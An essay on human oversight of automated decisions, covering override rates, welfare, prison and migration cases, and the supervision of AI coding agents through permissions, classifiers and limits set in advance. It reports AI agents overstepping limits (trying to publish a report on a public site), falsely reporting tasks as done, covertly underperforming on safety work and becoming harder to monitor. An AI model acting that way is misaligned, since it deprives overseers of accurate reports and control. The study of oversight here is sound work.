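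Telling reviewers how certain the system is has had mixed results. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither stated confidence nor explanations made a significant difference. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found a benefit. In it, 72 doctors received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The signal would help less with mistakes that all the models make, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

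The software's uncertainty might be more useful for choosing which cases a person reviews. Suppose the software that errs in 1 per cent of 10,000 claims flags 1,000 as doubtful, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors. If the officer reviews only those claims, she corrects 32 errors and adds about 18, which leaves about 86. That is fewer than the 100 errors without review or the 258 when she reviews every claim. The gain depends on the flagged claims containing most of the errors, and the other 20 errors still reach claimants unchecked. Only 3 of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their results leaned towards a benefit, but there were too few experiments to establish one.

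Explanations may need to come with feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same body of research and found that explanations were associated with better combined human–AI results when people also learned whether decisions had turned out right, and with worse results when they did not. This finding comes from comparing different studies, so it needs further research and does not prove that feedback made the difference. Such feedback would be hard to provide in a benefits office, where the officer may never learn whether a refused claimant was honest.

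The evidence for training and time is weaker than their popularity suggests. After twenty hours of training, the Pakistani doctors could still be misled by planted errors, and the trial could not show whether the training had made them any more resistant. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that links time pressure to over-reliance, and their screeners had time to inspect the records. Reviewers probably need enough time to read a file before they can correct it, but time alone may not be enough.

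### What would settle the question

An agency could measure *e*, *d* and *f* by randomly assigning real cases to software alone, to officials alone, and to officials who review the software. It would need to establish the right answer in each case independently and follow the same reviewers for a year or more to see whether their attention or skill declined. Green similarly proposes that agencies test oversight before relying on it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also supports testing, and reports that researchers found people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when they received explanations.

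Such a trial needs many cases when the system is accurate. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 cases contain only about 100 errors. If reviewers caught 40 of them, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly lie between 30 and 50 per cent. Planting extra errors would give a more precise figure, but it would make errors more common than in real work and might keep reviewers unusually alert. A careful trial would therefore plant few errors and run for longer. The law may also prevent an agency from letting software decide alone, as in the child protection trial. The agency could then record what the software would have decided and compare it with what the officials did.

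Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that proving an overseer is biased requires knowing what an unbiased one would have decided, and that people dispute this when the question is whether a hiring decision was fair. An employer could still give the same ranked applications to two recruiters who work separately and apply the same idea of fairness, then check how much their overrides overlap. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, because they might share a prejudice. But if their overrides overlapped no more than chance would predict, the recruiters could not both be reliably finding the software's mistakes.

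## Whether organisations let reviewers disagree with the machine

A recruiter in such a test only has to find the mistakes, but in a real office she also has to act on them. That requires time to look into the case, information that backs up her suspicion, the authority to change the result, and some assurance that she won't suffer for it later. If she lacks any of these, she may let a mistake stand, and in the employer's records she will look the same as a recruiter who never noticed it. Training might help recruiters who miss mistakes, but it doesn't fix the conditions that keep others from acting on the ones they see.

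### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Researchers have studied it unusually closely. People in the second group could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of people were put in the third group, which the program rated as furthest from finding work, and the job centres had almost nothing to offer them.

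The rating depended on 24 questions. The program took eight answers from existing files. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and picked each answer from a list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The counsellor could change the group that the program displayed, but she had to type in a reason, and a highlighted message reminded her that the system recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites early labour ministry figures showing that counsellors had changed 0.58 per cent of results. Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a result at least once, so ignorance of the option doesn't explain the low figure.

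Lack of time explains some of it. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, and in December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day at roughly seven minutes each, which takes seven to just over eight hours. A counsellor there couldn't write a justification without keeping somebody else waiting. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a change.

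*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the program, reluctant to overrule it openly, and sometimes willing to work around it. They could get a different result by choosing different answers in the interview. The workarounds were not always kind. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work left out homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for some homeless people. Another strategy was to put homeless people in the third group whatever their score.

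People in that group had no right of appeal, and some of those the researchers interviewed didn't know they had a profile. The program ended for reasons that had little to do with its reviewers. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which data it could use, and the government abolished the program the following year.

### Reading an override rate

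The share of outputs that reviewers change is called the *override rate*. In the earlier notation (*e* for the software's error rate, *d* for the share of errors corrected, *f* for the share of correct results overturned), it equals

ed + (1 − e)f

Two offices can have the same override rate even if their reviewers catch very different shares of the software's errors. Suppose two benefits offices each decide 10,000 claims, and officers in each correctly change 200 of the software's decisions, an override rate of 2 per cent. In the first office, the software made 250 errors, so the officers caught 80 per cent of them and left 50. In the second, it made 2,000 errors, so the officers caught 10 per cent and left 1,800.

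To tell the two offices apart, an auditor needs the error rate among the decisions that the officers *approved*, which is about 0.5 per cent in the first office and 18 per cent in the second. The auditor can estimate it by drawing approved cases at random and having experienced staff decide them again without seeing the software's answer. In a sample of 400 approved cases from each office, the auditor would expect about 2 errors in the first and 73 in the second, so even a fairly small study can expose reviewers who approve everything.

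Even without such an audit, the override rate sets a ceiling on what reviewers achieved, because they can't have corrected more errors than they changed results:

d ≤ override rate / e

Nobody measured the Polish program's error rate. If it put only 5 per cent of people in the wrong group, the overrides in the early figures corrected at most 12 per cent of its mistakes. The override rate in later data was still below 4 per cent, so if the program misplaced 20 per cent of people, overrides corrected fewer than one mistake in five.

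It was probably a poor program. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it relied on unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model, and used a formula fitted to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had in fact tuned the formula so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into the second group, a target that owed more to budgets than to anyone's prospects of work. Accuracy is therefore not a plausible explanation for how seldom the counsellors disagreed. (The ceiling applies only to recorded changes. Counsellors who adjusted the answers instead may have corrected more, or made matters worse.)

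A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that a government algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews. Officials who clear people like these will overrule the software constantly, and their override rate will reflect its errors more than their independence.

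### Catalonia's prisons

All prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a tool that rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors. About 100 employees, called validators, then decide whether the rating fits the data. The result goes into the report that a judge usually receives when a prisoner applies for parole. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official in charge of rehabilitation says that the rating guides decisions but does not determine them, and that the validators agree with it in at least 95 per cent of cases.

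According to an official report from 2014, the tool had rated 77 per cent of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 per cent of those who did not reoffend as low risk. Of the prisoners it rated medium or high, 82 per cent did not reoffend. These figures imply that the tool rated about 47 of every 100 prisoners medium or high, and that 38 of those 47 did not reoffend. If the validators changed five ratings in every 100, at least 33 of those 38 prisoners kept their ratings.

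These figures are less damning than they look, because a medium rating isn't a prediction that someone will reoffend. If a fifth of the people in a category go on to commit crimes, "medium risk" may be the right rating even though most of them never do, in which case a validator who confirms it has made no mistake. The two figures also come from different years, and the designers have since revised the tool. Before anyone can compare an override rate with an error rate, an agency has to define an error. For RisCanvi, a sensible definition would be a rating that differs from the one a well-informed expert would give the same prisoner on the same facts.

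The working conditions are more worrying. Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, reports on an audit by the company Eticas, which interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists. The audit found that many people who work with RisCanvi don't trust it and haven't been trained in how it weighs the factors. A validator who doesn't know the weights can hardly explain why a rating is wrong. The head of Eticas added that nobody collects data on how staff respond to the tool's suggestions.

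Staff may also be short of time. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid assessment at the time, because nobody had done one or it had expired. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025. Prisoners have little chance of appealing against a rating, since judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker.

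### The Home Office's tagging tool

The most recent case is a dispute over whether the human review was real. The UK Home Office fits some migrants on immigration bail with GPS ankle tags, and officials must review each tag every three months. From November 2022 they had a program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which calculated a "harm score" and used it to set a minimum time on the ankle tag. The program then recommended whether the person should keep the tag or move to a handheld tracker that requires a fingerprint several times a day. It also filled in parts of the form the official used to record the outcome.

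Officials carried out 1,768 of these reviews in twelve weeks in the summer of 2023. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator, argues that inconsistent guidance and "design nudges" encouraged officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The complaint also covers IPIC, a larger system that ranks migrants' cases for enforcement action. It presents a campaign group's side of the argument, but rests largely on documents the Home Office released under freedom of information law.

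The Home Office says both tools only advise. It told the regulator, the ICO, that staff can accept or reject what IPIC recommends and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The ICO agreed in November 2024 that IPIC only makes recommendations, but it was ruling on a request for documents and did not comment on how thorough the human review was. There seem to be no public figures for how often officials rejected a recommendation from either tool, or for how long they spent on one. Without those numbers, neither outsiders nor the people wearing the tags can tell which side is right.

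The Home Office says it dropped the tagging tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International doubts that the tool was dropped, because a Home Office letter from May 2024 mentions an automated recommendation in an individual case.

### Systems that nobody could overrule

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking. From 2015, the government used software to look for welfare overpayments made as far back as 2010. The software relied on *income averaging*, which takes a person's yearly income from tax records and spreads it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden income while unemployed, even though she correctly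 reported earning nothing.

Any officer who saw her payslips could have spotted this within minutes. But iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's finding that the automation followed business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A settlement of A$1.2 billion followed, and a later government created thousands of permanent public service jobs to bring people back into the service.

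Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. More reviewers would have helped the woman in the example only if the department had let them cancel her debt, and it resisted much weightier objections for three years.

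Carlo gave the UK committee the example of a score that helps decide who is offered a liver transplant. Carlo said that no human oversaw the score and that patients could not appeal. Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver, worked out that her age counted against her so heavily that no change in her other data would have led to an offer.

### Why reviewers keep quiet

Most research on oversight has looked for psychological reasons why reviewers defer to the machine. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 preprint on the Polish program, instead examines reviewers' circumstances and identifies four kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. Three incentives recur in the cases above, and none depends on automation bias.

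Disagreeing often takes more effort than agreeing. The Polish counsellor had to explain herself only when she departed from the program, so on a busy day she only had time to agree. An organisation could remove this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals, or by letting reviewers record a disagreement with one click and explain it later if somebody asks. The extra effort doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, though. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners often sought the approval they needed to go against the highest scores, and their supervisors apparently listened.

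Targets can have the same effect without mentioning the software. If a manager counts closed cases, reviewers have a reason to accept the recommendation, because that is the quickest way to close one. The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, but a target for the number of cases would be enough. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* cites a 2021 finding by inspectors that pressure to meet targets in another part of the department was damaging morale and driving staff away. In Poland, job centres with better results received extra money that they could pay out as bonuses, so a counsellor who moved a hard-to-place person out of the third group risked lowering her office's score.

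Reviewers who follow a bad system can end up in the moral crumple zone, but those who overrule it are more exposed to blame, because the file shows that they rejected its advice. Suppose a validator in a Catalan prison lowers ten prisoners' risk ratings and is right about nine. Those nine go home and attract no attention, but the tenth attacks someone, and the validator's name is on the form. If she cares about her career, she will stop lowering ratings, even though her judgement is good. Martínez Cristóbal, who studied RisCanvi and a Spanish police tool for domestic violence, concludes that an official culture of caution has led professionals to set aside their own judgement.

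This pressure has long existed in Spain. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) traces a ten-factor risk formula from 1993 to the murder of three girls in Alcàsser. One of the perpetrators had absconded while on temporary release from prison. Prisons still use the formula, and provincial courts cited it in more than 200 decisions in 2024 as a compelling reason to grant or refuse release. In several of these, the courts followed the formula over the recommendation of prison staff who knew the prisoner.

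### The case for discouraging overrides

Organisations can reasonably argue that the public also has an interest in consistency and speed. Poland's ministry introduced its program partly because critics had called the old system arbitrary, with different offices helping different people. If every counsellor may change any result, help again depends on which counsellor someone sees. Slow decisions also do harm. When the inspectors examined asylum casework in 2023, they blamed delays for a record backlog of more than 139,000 claimants.

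There is also evidence that overrides often don't help. The bail judges described earlier mostly did worse when they departed from the algorithm. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found that overrides by officers who supervise people convicted of US federal crimes changed the risk levels without improving the predictions. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who defends RisCanvi, found it about as accurate as human experts, useful for making consistent decisions, and more lenient than prison officials. If that is right, giving officials more freedom to overrule it could keep more people in prison.

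This defence depends on the tool being sound and saving time. Neither was true in Poland. The program treated identical answers identically, but counsellors recorded the same homelessness under different headings, so it was consistent only in processing answers that had been categorised arbitrarily. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the program useless in their daily work. The Home Office said it dropped the tagging tool because the evidence that it improved efficiency was weak.

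If the tool is sound, the defence supports limiting overrides openly. A prison service with good evidence that its staff make ratings worse could restrict changes to listed grounds, such as a factual error in the file, and tell prisoners that the tool largely decides. It could then no longer cite its validators as a safeguard, and prisoners would have a stronger claim to the legal protections for automated decisions. The defence can't justify telling the public that a person decides while making it hard for that person to disagree.

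### What organisations would have to publish

An agency could largely settle whether its reviewers are free to disagree with the machine by publishing how often they override it, alongside an audited error rate. It should report harsher and more lenient changes separately, because reviewers who only make results harsher do not protect the people affected by the decisions. The audit should cover random samples of the results reviewers approved and those they overrode, both chosen by someone outside the agency. Publishing the time spent on each case would help explain the results.

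Separate figures on how often each office overrules the software would be especially revealing. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many Polish job centres the computer's result was effectively final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. All of them used the same software. If one office overrules it ten times as often as another with similar clients, the software doesn't explain the difference, and an audit can show which office puts a larger share of its clients in the right group.

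An agency could also test how requiring written justification for overrides affects reviewers' decisions. It could drop the requirement for three months in half of its offices, chosen at random. If overrides rose and audited errors fell, the requirement had been stopping reviewers from correcting mistakes they saw. If overrides and errors both rose, it had been preventing bad overrides. If nothing changed, the problem was probably what reviewers could see, or what they feared would happen to them if they disagreed with the machine.

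Nobody can cheat IPIC by learning that officials rejected 3 per cent of its recommendations, or that an auditor thought they should have rejected 12 per cent. The usual objection to disclosure is that people will exploit it, and the Home Office argued that migrants who knew how IPIC worked could make false claims to get a low priority. That may be a reason to keep some of the rules secret, but not the override rate.

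## Whether people can stay in charge of systems that act fast and in many steps

An override rate is meaningful only if reviewers had a chance to look at the cases, and some systems make far too many decisions for that. If a payments company's software approved or blocked a million card transactions a day, spending two minutes reviewing each one would take about 33,000 hours, or about 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Cutting the time to ten seconds would reduce this to about 350 people, but they would have time to do little more than click a button.

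A rich enough company could hire 4,200 reviewers, but no one it hired could react fast enough to supervise emergency braking. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to notice a child in the road and brake has already travelled 21 metres. Automatic braking acts sooner than the driver can, so people can only set its limits in advance and review the results. Baum and Laux point out that this changes what the person judges. Someone who watches a system live or reads its logs later judges whether a particular decision was acceptable, while someone who sets its limits has to judge whether they are right for all the decisions still to come.

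That is manageable for brakes, which do one thing that engineers can test thousands of times, but it is harder for software that chooses its own steps.

### What AI agents change

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts through other software. Suppose the benefits office uses one to keep its claims up to date. The agent reads files, writes to claimants for missing documents, sends a reminder and suspends a claim if nothing arrives within 28 days. A claimant who spends five weeks in hospital comes home to find her payments stopped, and over a year the agent may do this mostly to people who are ill. An officer who checked any single step would find it in order and would not see this pattern.

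Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, about 18 per cent of tasks will contain at least one error. Yet a person who checked every step would see about 999 good ones for each bad one, and people are poor at spotting rare faults.

Agents also improvise when a step fails, and the alternative they choose can be dangerous even if the original task was routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company, which develops the Claude models. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt.

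### How programmers supervise their agents

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It can ask the programmer for permission before each action, or it can run by itself until the programmer interrupts.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests. Most of the requested commands are probably harmless, so careful users might approve nearly as many. In a better test of whether people catch dangerous requests, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and, partway through, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their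 own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work, though they knew that someone was evaluating them.

Programmers who check an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way, perhaps because the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and face more requests. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and did not aim for a representative sample.

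People give ordinary reasons for not supervising agents closely. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one practitioner often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and another said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. A study of 12 people's everyday use of AI in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that lapses in effective oversight often happened without the user's knowledge. A company therefore can't rely on asking its staff whether they supervise their agents.

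People change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but someone who approves nothing in advance also has more to interrupt. Also, 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so not all of them were corrections.

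Frequent objections don't ensure a safe result either. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users pushed back after roughly 46 per cent of their prompts, regardless of how much of the coding they left to the agent. Yet when they left all of it to the agent, a scanning tool found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. Differences between the users and projects may explain part of that gap. Users who object to every problem they notice can still miss security weaknesses.

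People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. The longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Limits set in advance

If people can't follow every step an AI agent takes, they might do better to focus on what happens before and after it runs. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea as *anticipatory oversight*, in which a person sets limits before the agent starts, inspects what it did, and revises the limits for the next round.

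Their example is a professor whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. Instead she writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason such as a full diary. When she reviews the week, she sees that it has mostly turned away students, who tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down that supervising students matters more to her than talking to journalists, because she had never needed to. She adds it, and the agent should behave differently the next week.

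Managers have long delegated by setting goals, leaving people to work and assessing the results. But human subordinates pick up unwritten expectations from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask whether they have understood. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on either with an AI agent, so the person in charge has to write down much more.

The method works only if the professor can state her limits as reasons that allow exceptions, since a closed list of rules would not capture what she cares about. She must also be able to compare the agent's record with those reasons, including patterns across many actions, and her changes must take effect before the next round. Baum and colleagues match these technical conditions to the abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for overseers of high-risk systems. A readable record helps her understand and monitor the agent, and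 limits stated as reasons help her interpret what it does. Limits she can change, together with automatic tripwires, let her override or stop it. The mapping leaves out the remaining ability, awareness of automation bias. This gap matters because someone who skims a week of plausible log entries is as exposed to the bias as someone who approves a command.

There is some evidence that people are better at overseeing plans than single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. Plans may simply contain more to object to, but they also let people judge the whole task before any of it happens. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already start overseeing agents when they configure them and plan the work. When Wu and colleagues asked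 what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents that stay within bounds, show what they are doing or can undo it.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the paperwork could create an illusion of control, with limits that nobody enforces and inspections that nobody takes seriously. Their account also covers only one person supervising agents, and they say it would need further work to apply to institutions. This is a serious limitation because most organisations that must comply with Article 14 are employers, banks and public bodies, where one department may write the limits and another read the logs.

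### Who judges the individual case

A benefits office that sets limits in advance is judging a class of claims rather than each claim. If its rule is to suspend every claim after 28 days without a reply, nobody has judged the claim of a woman who couldn't reply because she was in hospital. Aristotle described this problem with general rules, which cannot fit every case.

The office could instead tell the agent to suspend a claim "unless there is a good reason for the silence". This is closer to what Baum and colleagues recommend, and it could save her payments. But the agent would then decide whether being in hospital is a good reason and whether there is enough evidence that she was there. Limits that allow more exceptions leave more of the judgement to the agent.

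Handing some cases back to a person partly solves this problem. The office could require an officer to decide whenever a suspension would leave someone unable to pay rent. The officer would have time to consider those cases properly because the agent would handle the rest. However, the office can write such rules only for problems it foresees, and the cases it doesn't foresee may be the ones that most need a person's judgement.

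A broader trigger for human review would cover every action that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At two minutes each, reviewing those 8,000 or so actions would occupy about 33 people for a day, compared with 4,200 for the whole sample. On these figures, people could feasibly decide on every irreversible action. But Claude classified the actions, so reviewers would depend on software to select what they review. It also classified each action separately, so a suspended benefit counts as reversible even if it leads to an eviction.

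Setting limits in advance therefore fits much better with the view that people must be able to override and stop a system than with the view that a person must decide. The suspension would probably still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, because no officer considered the claim.

Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer to the people it harms, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. She may be able to justify or excuse what happened, and having to answer for it does not mean she deserves blame. The claimant would then have someone who must explain the suspension, as defenders of a human decision rightly want, but this would not mean that anyone had considered the claimant's case before her payments stopped.

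### When the system is the main source of information

If an agent takes 400 actions overnight, the officer who checks on it in the morning will probably read its summary. She could understand the summary completely and still be mistaken about what happened. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not.

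Reading the agent's reasoning may help, but *Let the Agent Do It?* found that it helps only when people can keep up with the reasoning and understand it. The reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

People make informed decisions from reports they didn't write. A finance director relies on accounts that staff prepare, but auditors check those accounts by counting the stock in the warehouse. Similarly, the benefits officer could compare the agent's summary with the mail server's record of letters sent and the bank's record of payments, provided the agent can't alter either record. These records show what the agent did, but not why.

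*When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a paper by the American educational charity DG Humana, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has forty minutes to check two hundred ranked applicants, or 12 seconds each. She can move any name, but she can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to tell her. Rights to notice and a hearing are usually thought of as protection for the people affected by a decision. The overseer also needs those people to have these rights, because an affected person may be the only source of information that the system has not already filtered, such as the fact that a claimant was in hospital.

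### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to train models to accept human correction, and the two leading American companies publish documents describing the behaviour they want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent. Its models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. They should treat instructions as "ordinarily" the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves them some room to judge when an instruction is a poor guide.

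In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give a very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, generally ahead of its other ethical judgements. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape monitoring to resist being stopped or retrained. Anthropic reasons that training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model, so people need to be able to correct it even when it is confident that it is right.

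Both documents describe the companies' aims, which training doesn't always achieve. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. An overseer can't respond to this kind of covert resistance as she could to an open refusal, because she doesn't know about it and thinks she is still in charge.

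The documents also let the companies set the final limits on what their models will do. A benefits office can instruct an agent built on one of these models, but the company that trained the model decides which instructions the agent will refuse. The claimant has no say in the office's instructions or the company's limits unless the law gives her one.

### Slower agents or automated checks

Some people conclude that agents should have no more freedom than humans can effectively supervise. Baum and colleagues hold that deployment of a high-risk agent should wait until someone can meet their conditions for it. They leave open whether deploying it sooner would also break Article 14, whose requirements vary with the risk and the setting. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), UK prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to unite behind the principle that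 humans must always retain control over AI systems. Neither position requires a person to approve every step, but both give human control priority over speed.

Others would let software check software under rules that people write. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026. A separate program, called a classifier, now examines each action before it happens. It lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Organisations can add actions for it to always block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

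In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6 per cent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier.

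These results are strong evidence that tired people are bad at approving commands, but weaker evidence that the classifier is good enough. The comparison of real sessions was not randomised, and a model did the grading. The experiment measured how many dangerous commands the classifier caught, but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked. Anthropic also benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who adopted the new mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

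Supporters of automated checks can reply that requiring human approval doesn't make people approve carefully. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission requests or told the program to stop asking about commands. A rule that people evade may protect them less than an imperfect check that runs every time. This argument is convincing for programming, where most dangerous commands look dangerous, but much less so for the benefits office, where a letter suspending a sick woman's claim looks just like one suspending the claim of someone who has moved abroad.

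The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers take a position between the two. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that the EU should enforce its existing laws without weakening them. It says lower-risk uses may develop faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers, and to learn from failures and near misses.

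Sorting uses by how reversible they are is sensible because it puts scarce human attention where mistakes do lasting damage. But it will miss harm that builds up through reversible steps unless someone assesses the whole process. The call for independent evaluation matters just as much, because the agent's developer also produced most of the best figures on how people supervise it.

### A test of the rival arrangements

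A government could compare three of these arrangements by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents working under each. In the first, a person approves each action. In the second, a person sets limits and inspects the results. In the third, software checks each action and a person decides only the irreversible ones. An independent body would run the trial for several months with staff doing their normal jobs. It would plant two kinds of test in a copy of the system, so that no real claimant suffered: single dangerous actions, and harmful patterns made up of harmless-looking steps. It would then count the harms each arrangement missed, the legitimate actions it blocked and the hours of human work it took.

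The trial could also test whether limits set in advance control an agent. The evaluators would change one limit, such as the rule on silent claimants, and see whether the agent's behaviour changed in the cases that limit covers and stayed the same elsewhere. If not, the office's rules would have no reliable effect, and better inspections or more limits would not put the office in charge.

The evaluators could test whether the inspectors were informed by giving half of them only the agent's summary and the other half the payment records and claimants' complaints as well. If both groups found the planted patterns equally often, the office could reasonably rely on the summary. If the group with only the summary missed most of what the other group found, the office would have to pay for independent records and the time to read them, or give the agent less to do.

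## What the principle requires at each stage of a system's life

Few public bodies will run a trial that careful before they adopt a system, but all of them have to settle who may refuse it, and when. Take a city that wants software to flag welfare claims for fraud checks. Suppose the city pays benefits to 100,000 people and the numbers match the earlier example: 1,000 people are cheating, and the software flags 800 of them along with 4,950 honest claimants. The city could divide the decisions like this:

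| Stage | Who judges | What they must know | What they can refuse | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | City council | How common fraud is, and what simpler checks would find | The whole project | Published reasons, alternatives and vote |
| What to predict | Head of benefits, with a welfare lawyer | How fraud differs from honest error | A target that mixes the two | Written definition, with exclusions |
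| Which data | Head of benefits, with the data protection officer | Where each field comes from and whom it could disadvantage | Any field or source | List of accepted and rejected fields, with reasons |
| Testing | Evaluator independent of the supplier | True outcomes for flagged and random claims | A pass | Results by group, and pass marks fixed beforehand |
| Launch | Director of benefits | Test results, staffing, and what a flag sets off | Switching it on | Signed decision naming who can stop it |
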